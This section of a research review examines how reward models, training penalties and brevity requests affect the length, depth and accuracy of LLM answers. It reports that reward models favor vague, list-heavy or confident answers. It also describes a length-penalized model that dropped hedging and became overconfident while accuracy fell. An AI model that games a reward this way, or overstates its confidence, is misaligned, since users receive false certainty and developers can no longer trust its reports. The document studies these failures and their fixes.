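### Broad answers and deep ones

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges favor answers that only look better. The researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer to add one feature, such as length or jargon. Rewriting can change things nobody asked for, so GPT-4o rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers then compared the two rewrites, which should differ mainly in that feature.

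The study used 100 questions for each feature and took the majority choice of three people for each pair. The four reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset.

| Added feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Less often than people | About 50% |
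| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

People chose the longer version only a third of the time, although Arena's voters tend to favor longer answers. This may be because longer answers on Arena often contain more useful information, whereas GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

The vagueness test is the most directly relevant to depth. Its questions were mostly about research on language processing. Each question had two answers. One touched on many aspects without developing any, and the other developed the most relevant aspect. The researchers asked for roughly equal lengths, so length should explain little of the result. For a question about research on how computers can ask clarifying questions, the specific answer discussed what particular language models had made possible, while the vague one had short entries on data, methods, evaluation, applications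 and future challenges.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, which is worse than chance. LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favored vague answers more than people did. However, the three human judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the test was for, so they may have been harsher on vague answers. A newcomer to the field might also prefer an overview of many topics to a detailed account of one.

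Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have picked up and exaggerated these preferences. The data explain the models' preference for vague answers less well, because people's choices in the training data had about the same relation to vagueness as their choices in the rewritten pairs. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that raters find less to mark down in vague statements because such statements are hard to prove wrong.

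Adding training pairs in which the vague answer lost reduced the preference by about 30 percentage points, so the preference depends on the training data. The study didn't use these reward models to train a chat model, so it doesn't show how much they contribute to the shallow answers users receive.

### Thin answers under trivial rules

A rule unrelated to content can also make a model's answer thin. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such rules, including bans on commas, on lists and on the word "the". The researchers asked seven chat models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without these rules. GPT-4o compared each restricted answer with an ordinary one and rated both for comprehensiveness from 1 to 10. The researchers also tested versions of three of the models that had only been pretrained.

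| Model | Change in chat version | Change in version with only pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | −11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | −8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | +7% |

The paper's main range of 14% to 48% combines results from two judges. The 14% is Mistral's loss as judged by GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini itself had to follow the rules, its average answer shrank from 472 words to 216.

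A judge might mark down a shorter answer even if it contained just as much information. The researchers therefore had ten people with scientific or technical training rate answers from three of the models without knowing which answers were restricted. The restricted answers' ratings were 17% to 47% lower for comprehensiveness, and the drop for helpfulness was almost as large. Their ratings for conciseness were lower too, so the raters didn't think the restricted answers said the same thing in fewer words.

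GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in a sample of ordinary answers and checked which of them appeared in the restricted answers. The restricted answers were 49% as long and kept 49.8% of the claims. That probably overstates the loss, because even two unrestricted answers to the same question would make some different claims. For example, when Mistral couldn't use lists, its answers kept only 59% of the original claims, but they were slightly longer than usual, and GPT-4o rated the answers under this rule only 2.8% less comprehensive. Mistral had presumably replaced many of the missing claims with others.

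A user who sees only the thin answer may not notice that anything is missing. The rules appeared to reduce quality by 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, but its ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 23.4% when it saw the two answers side by side.

### Evidence for a planning failure

To test whether the models wrote less because they couldn't say as much without commas or "the", Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer to follow the rule. Llama 3.1 8B's rewritten answers were 96% of its usual length, compared with 49% when it had to follow the rule from the start. Mistral kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen2.5 kept 59% instead of 13%.

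For example, Qwen2.5 normally explained vaccines in 402 words and seven numbered steps. When told not to use "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. When it rewrote its original answer without "the", it kept all seven steps and used 323 words.

The researchers call this a planning failure, meaning that the model could write a full answer under the rule but plans a short one. The rewrites show that inability can't be the main cause for Llama and Mistral, although Qwen2.5 did have real trouble writing without commas. But the experiment measured how many words the models recovered, and nobody rated the quality of the rewrites. The rewriting instructions also told the models to stay comprehensive, which the original prompts hadn't. A fairer test would add that request to the original prompts too.

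The researchers also used probes to predict an answer's length before the model started writing. The predictions explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length, and they worked best for the models that lost the most under the rules. As with the probes of Dong and colleagues, this is weak evidence of planning, because a probe could predict length just by detecting the ban.

The rules had small and inconsistent effects on the pretrained versions of the models, so post-training must have introduced much of the fragility. However, the pretrained versions' ordinary answers were already worse, so they had less room to decline. The paper's explanation is that post-training teaches a model a few templates for good answers, and when a rule blocks part of a template, the model falls back on a minimal answer. This remains a conjecture because the study didn't vary the training examples.

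Another test seems to support the template explanation. When the researchers told Qwen2.5 to skip opening phrases such as "Certainly!" and start with the first substantive sentence, its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and became 40% less comprehensive. The opening phrase may normally trigger the model's template for a long answer. But the model may also have treated the instruction as a sign that the user was in a hurry, much as models seem to treat a generous word limit as a request for a longer answer.

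A request for plain language had a larger effect, with a loss of 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and 50% for Qwen2.5. Some of that loss is appropriate because the request ruled out technical terms. But Qwen2.5's answers also shrank from 436 words to 145, even though everyday explanations usually need more words than technical ones. Someone who asks only for easier words may therefore get less information too.

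### When a simpler answer becomes a false one

Leaving things out is part of any good simplification. The result becomes an oversimplification when the missing information makes the answer false, or useless for what the reader wants to do. One trial, for instance, found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The participants were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took other diabetes medicines. Here are two ways to simplify that:

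- "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide once a week controlled their blood sugar better than those who took a placebo."
- "Dulaglutide is a safe and effective treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes."

Both use everyday words. The first leaves out the doses and the other medicines. It is true and tells a patient's family what the trial found, but it is too simple for a doctor who needs to know what dose to prescribe. The second turns a result about 26 weeks into a general statement and adds a claim about safety that the trial's conclusion doesn't make. It closely follows a sentence that Llama 3.3 70B wrote when summarizing the trial.

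*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. A summary counted as overgeneralized if it drew a broader kind of conclusion that the source had avoided. It could do this by describing a whole category of people instead of the participants, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

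The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts were overgeneralized. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

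Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so the highest possible count was 80. Llama 3.3 came close. Some of these changes are mild. For example, ChatGPT changed a finding that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats into one that it "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would find misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so the counts don't show how many summaries were false.

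They also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Those experts were writing for other experts, and the gap might have been smaller in a comparison with press releases.

It's unclear why the models overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, and that RLHF trains models to give them. Models may also have learned to overgeneralize from scientists, who often do it too, but the study tested neither explanation.

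It did find an effect of temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At the lowest setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a typical setting for chat. Randomness in word choice therefore seems to contribute, although most chatbot users can't change this setting.

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, but reduced the number of broad conclusions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers tested only one wording of the request, so other wordings might work better. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

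### What requests for brevity do to accuracy

A user who is tired of long answers may ask for short ones, but doing so can make a model less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions based on satirical news and misleading forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. There was no such plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between Italy and France.

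Each model received about 430 questions with neutral instructions or none, and about 446 with a request to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words". Three LLM judges decided whether the model had repeated the false information as fact. Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with a drop of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

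Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that correcting a false assumption takes more space than a brief answer allows. Nobody tested this, and it can't be the full explanation, because a correction like "There is no such plan" is only five words. A request for a few words may instead lead the model to supply the short fact the question seems to call for, such as the name of a country.

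The result is weak evidence about requests for brevity in general, because most people who ask for a short answer don't base their question on a joke. The tests also left out reasoning models. Giskard later added some, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that they did no better than other models on questions with subtle false assumptions, but it gives no new results for brevity.

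Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite effect. From 1,485 benchmark questions, Hakim selected the 115 on which small models had beaten large ones. Telling the models to be brief on these questions raised the accuracy of four larger models from about 40% to 66% and slightly lowered that of three small models. Hakim concludes that long answers had introduced errors.

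The choice of questions probably exaggerates the gain. Hakim chose questions on which the large models had done unusually badly, so almost any change to the prompt could have brought their scores closer to normal. Likewise, the small models' scores had more room to fall. The benefit also varied by task. Large models overtook small ones on school mathematics and science, but the gap between them didn't narrow on reading comprehension.

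The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone solving a math problem needs one correct answer, and a shorter explanation leaves fewer places for a mistake. But when a question contains a false assumption, the user needs the model to reject the question, and asking for a few words seems to make that less likely.

Brief answers can also appear more accurate than they are. Researchers often measure faithfulness by checking whether a source supports each claim in an answer, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer that can fail the check. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* tested this by scoring 150 answers of different lengths.

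The 2026 paper found that longer answers tended to score lower on one set of questions (a correlation of −0.56), but on two other sets the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. So if a model scores higher after being asked to be brief, part of the reason may be that its answers are shorter.

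## What has been tried to fix the mismatch, and what does each fix cost?

Developers can shorten a model's answers by changing what training rewards, or they can let users set the length themselves. Training changes the default response, so it also affects users who don't think to ask for a different length. But most training methods push every answer in the same direction, regardless of the user.

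### A length penalty in DPO

DPO can amplify a slight preference for longer answers, much as RLHF does. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were on average 5% longer than the rejected ones in the conversations and 8% longer in the summaries. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

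To counter this, the researchers added a penalty to the goal of training:

average reward − α × length − β × (divergence from the original model)

Length is in tokens, and α sets how much each token costs. The formula for the best possible model gains the same term:

new probability = original probability × e^((reward − α × length) / β) / Z

DPO has no separate reward model to subtract the penalty from, so the penalty has to go into the loss. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

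reward = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + α × length + constant

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out when the Bradley–Terry formula compares them. The loss for a pair is then:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d)))

d = β × (ln ratio for the chosen answer − ln ratio for the rejected answer) + α × (chosen length − rejected length)

The "ln ratio" is ln(new probability / original probability). Without the α term, this is ordinary DPO.

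The plus sign before α looks wrong, because it seems to give longer answers credit. But a larger d means that the formula already expects the chosen answer to win, so training has less reason to make that answer more likely. Suppose α is 0.01 and training is just starting, so the new and original models are identical and both ratios are zero. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, d is 1 and the formula already gives it a 73% chance of winning. If it is 100 tokens shorter, d is −1 and its chance is 27%. The strength of the push from each pair is proportional to the chance the formula gives to the wrong winner, so a win by the shorter answer counts 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7 times as much as a win by the longer one. (*Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, which used this method for comparison, reports having to reverse the sign in the published formula. The plus sign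 follows from the derivation, so the remark may refer to an earlier version.)

With the penalty, models wrote only slightly more than the model had before DPO. Park and colleagues checked quality by having GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. The penalty slightly raised the win rate on conversations and lowered it on summaries, but they considered neither change statistically significant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) disagree about one setting, in which the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. With 256 answers per model, that drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports their view, although each result comes from a single training run.

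The paper's headline improvement of up to 20% comes from comparing models whose answers were about the same length. A penalized model with a β of 0.05 wrote about as much as an unpenalized one with a β of 0.5 and won far more often. But the smaller β also let the penalized model learn more from the data, so the penalty wasn't the only difference.

The penalty may help a model learn something other than length. Without it, the model's answers to the conversation prompts nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made the answers longer. The penalized model improved steadily over two passes and ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

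The same penalty had less encouraging results on a larger model. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, it shortened Llama 2 70B's default responses from 211 words to 187 with little change in the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded out of 10, fell from 7.45 to 6.53. The MT-Bench judge doesn't correct for length, so some of that drop may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

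### Removing length from a reward model

Developers who use a separate reward model can try to correct that model. It converts a question and an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and calculates a score from them. *One Bias After Another* describes a way to remove the part of the state that represents length.

The researchers showed each reward model long and short correct answers to the same math questions. They averaged the internal states for the long answers, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave them a direction, p, in which the state moves as answers get longer. They then removed that direction from every state before the model calculated its score:

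corrected state = state − (p · state) × p

The product p · state measures how far the state extends in the direction of p. If a state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and length corresponded only to the first, then p would be (1, 0), p · state would be 3, and the corrected state would be (0, 4). The score would then depend only on the second number.

The researchers tested the method on school math problems with three solutions each: an incorrect one, a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), and a wordy rewrite of the correct one (about 480 words). A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or wordy. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution, in percent.

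| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The old DeBERTa model mostly recognized long answers, which made it seem good at recognizing verbose correct ones. When the two answers were about the same length, it did no better than chance, and removing the length direction removed its apparent skill.

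The four newer reward models had the opposite bias. Their accuracy was 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was wordy, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers think this went too far. A chat model trained with such a reward model could learn to be brief even when a user needs a full explanation. Some of the drop may have occurred because a small model wrote the wordy versions and may have made the solutions less clear.

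Removing the length direction narrowed the gap for all four newer models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama 8B was not statistically significant. It reduced general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the average across all five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method also helped four of the five reward models choose better answers to general questions. In this test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. Lamparth and colleagues report that, after a correction for length, these four modified models' picks won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with the original models' picks. The modified version of the fifth, Allen AI's model, won only 46.2%, although it had gained the most on the wordy math answers.

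### A penalty that made a model overconfident

A model can respond to a length penalty by dropping something useful. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from each reward:

new reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, a 300-token answer loses 8 × 3 = 24 points and a 200-token answer loses 16. The longer answer therefore needs a score more than 8 points higher to come out ahead. At λ = 4, it needs only 4 points. (In the experiment, training answers couldn't exceed 256 tokens, so the largest possible penalty was about 20 points.)

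The researchers trained the model four times at each of three values of λ. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on trivia questions where it had to write an answer and state how likely that answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
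| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The stronger penalty made answers 17% shorter than training without a penalty did, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling which answers were right. The chance that it was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them.

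Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that reward models give confident answers higher scores and that hedging takes extra words, so a model that drops "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" avoids some of the penalty and may also get a higher score. *One Bias After Another* supports part of this explanation. It tested the same reward model, Skywork-Llama 8B, and found that adding that kind of hedge to correct answers lowered the model's accuracy by 27 points on average. Nobody checked whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change during training, or whether the trained model declined to answer more questions.

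The experiment used one small chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a larger model might have found a better way to shorten its answers. The four runs at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger than 15 points. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be conclusive. A mild penalty may therefore be fairly safe, but a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the strong penalty a success too.

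### Why tests on old answers can miss the problem

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, checking that its scores no longer depend on length and that it still gives the better answer in each pair a higher score. But training then produces new answers and favors those that the corrected reward model scores highly.

Suppose 1% of the old answers are short, confident and wrong, and the corrected reward model scores them 0.5 higher than the rest. A test on the old answers would find a problem with only 1% of them. But if β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of such answers by e^(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148, so they would make up about 60% of the trained model's answers.

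Lamparth and colleagues proved that a better test on the old answers can't fully solve this problem. They constructed four cases that share the same old answers, reward model and correction, but start training from different chat models. Every test on the old answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. But after training, the correction succeeds in the first case, helps but also changes another feature in the second, does harm by shifting the bias to another feature in the third, and simply lowers quality in the fourth.

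They also found a practical example in post-hoc reward calibration, which estimates the average score a reward model gives to answers of each length and subtracts it. Across all the answers in one test, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing an answer with a reward model involves comparing only answers to the same question. Within those groups, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five reward models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

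The calibration method could subtract too much from the scores of the longer answers to each question if questions that call for long answers also tend to get high-scoring ones. It would treat that difference between questions as a bias towards length. For two of the five reward models, the answers chosen after calibration were slightly worse than those chosen before.

A developer can detect such failures by training one model with the corrected reward and another with the original, then comparing their answers. The comparison has to cover quality and other features that might have changed, such as confidence and flattery. Using each reward model to pick the best of many answers can substitute for training and takes less compute.

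Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, many of them about length. None included enough information to show that its correction had removed a bias without creating or worsening another.

| Evidence about the new answers | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the checks on other features were insufficient | 12 |
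| The effect on quality wasn't measured or couldn't be separated from other changes | 13 |

The published results for these 30 can't rule out a side effect like the overconfidence in the Llama experiment, and none of them measured confidence in the new answers, but this doesn't mean that all 30 failed. Two of the five failures appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. One of those two methods came from *One Bias After Another*, a paper that several of the same researchers had written.

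### A lower average is not a better fit

Even without side effects, a model can't learn when to be brief from a uniform length penalty, because the penalty on a 300-token answer is the same whether the user is a child or a microbiologist. Suppose a model writes 260 words about antibiotics for everyone, when a child wants 80, a nurse 200 and a microbiologist 500. If a penalty cuts every answer to 200 words, the nurse gets the length she wanted, but the child still gets 120 words too many, and the microbiologist's answer is now 300 words short instead of 240.

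The reward model can still score a longer answer higher when the prompt shows that the user is an expert, but the penalty means every detailed answer needs a higher score to beat a shorter one.

ALBM, a method in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, uses a reward model that scores length separately from other qualities and learns how much weight to give length for each prompt. In a test on general questions, GPT-4o rated the resulting chat model's answers better than those of an ordinarily trained model in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with the rest tied. The ALBM model's answers were also shorter, averaging 228 tokens compared with 261.

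For comparison, the same test included a model trained on data balanced so that longer answers had no overall advantage. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o rated them better than the ordinary model's answers in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%. These results come from single training runs with a small model, but they suggest that deciding when length is useful works better than removing its influence. ALBM still uses only the prompt, so it can't adjust for who is asking the bare antibiotics question.

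### Training on different length limits

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* starts from the view that many questions have no single right answer length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant, reading on a phone or using a laptop. The researchers therefore trained models to follow a stated length limit instead of pushing them towards one length.

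Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), turns ordinary preference data into examples with word limits. Suppose people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. LIFT creates two new training pairs from this:

| Limit added to the question | Preferred answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 210 words | The 200-word answer | Both fit, so the original preference stands |
| 150 words | The 120-word answer | The 200-word answer is too long |

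If people originally preferred the longer answer, each answer wins in one of the two new pairs, depending only on the length limit, but if they preferred the shorter answer, it wins in both. The researchers made 5,954 pairs this way from about 3,000 originals and added them to the ordinary data, so the model was also trained to answer without a limit.

They then gave Llama 2 70B about 800 general requests, each with a word limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models of the time. Each Llama answer was compared with that shortest answer and automatically lost if it went over the limit.

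| Training of Llama 2 70B | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| DPO with LIFT data | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |

With the penalty, the model broke fewer length limits because it wrote less in general. As the researchers tightened the limits, the penalized model broke them more and more often, much like the model trained with ordinary DPO. When the limits were a tenth of their original length, the ordinary DPO model broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT model still broke fewer than 10%.

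LIFT didn't consistently shorten answers when the prompt set no length limit. Llama 2 70B wrote 220 words on average after LIFT and 211 after ordinary DPO, with win rates of 9.9% and 8.6% on the standard AlpacaEval test. Llama 3 8B's answers fell from 188 words to 158, and its win rate fell slightly, from 7.8% to 7.2%.

The LIFT researchers tested only maximum lengths, and every request used the same wording as in training, so LIFT might work less well for a user who writes "keep it under a paragraph". LARFT and the running word counts that Xiao and colleagues tried also aim to make a model follow a length the user has already chosen.

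The idea behind LIFT could extend to users who describe themselves. A developer could pair the same two answers about antibiotics with "I'm nine" in one example and "I'm a microbiologist" in another, and reverse which answer is preferred. That would reward the model for responding to the user, which a uniform penalty doesn't do. It would also take more work, because a program can check a word limit by counting, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide which answer suits a nine-year-old. If the judge were wrong about what suits a nine-year-old, the model would learn the same mistake.

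### Settings and written rules

OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity setting that lets developers choose among three levels of answer length. "Low" produces terse answers with little prose, "medium" is the default, and "high" suits teaching, audits and handing over work. The guide recommends changing this setting instead of rewriting the prompt. It calls the setting a hint to the model, so "low" doesn't guarantee a particular number of words.

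Developers have reported mixed results with the verbosity setting. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user found that "low" had no effect on GPT-5.1 when reasoning was off. A reply describes the setting as working consistently and shows what appears to be the mechanism, a line in the model's hidden instructions that requests a verbosity of 1, 2 or 5 on a ten-point scale. The reply suggests adding a more direct instruction, such as a limit of one sentence and 15 words. Both accounts come from users, not OpenAI, and neither includes a systematic test. If the reply is right about the mechanism, the setting is another written instruction, and how much it shortens an answer depends on what the model has learned to associate with the number.

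The verbosity setting also changes length and detail together. A low setting might remove an unneeded closing summary, but it might equally remove the explanation of how resistance arises. A developer who chooses one level for a whole app chooses it for every user, including those who don't know the setting exists.

Companies also write general rules about length into system prompts. Claude 3's prompt, quoted in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, called for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex, open-ended ones. In 2024, the researchers who quoted it knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 4.8 describes behavior similar to what the Claude 3 prompt called for.

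A rule like this is more flexible than a uniform penalty and would prevent much of the excess text that YapBench measures. But it depends on the question rather than the person asking, so a model could follow it perfectly and still give the child, the nurse and the microbiologist the same answer.

A user can state a standing preference that is more specific than the company's. This helped in the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, though length accounted for only part of the gain. Le Jeune and colleagues found that many models accepted false assumptions more often when asked to be brief, so a standing request for brevity carries that risk.

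With settings and standing preferences, the user also has to notice that an answer has the wrong length or depth and work out what to change. That may suit an experienced user, and most participants in Panigrahi and August's study liked having a slider. It is harder for someone new to a subject, who may not know that a fuller explanation exists. Even the nurse may want two sentences about a drug's dose and, ten minutes later, a full page on its interactions, so she would have to keep changing the setting.
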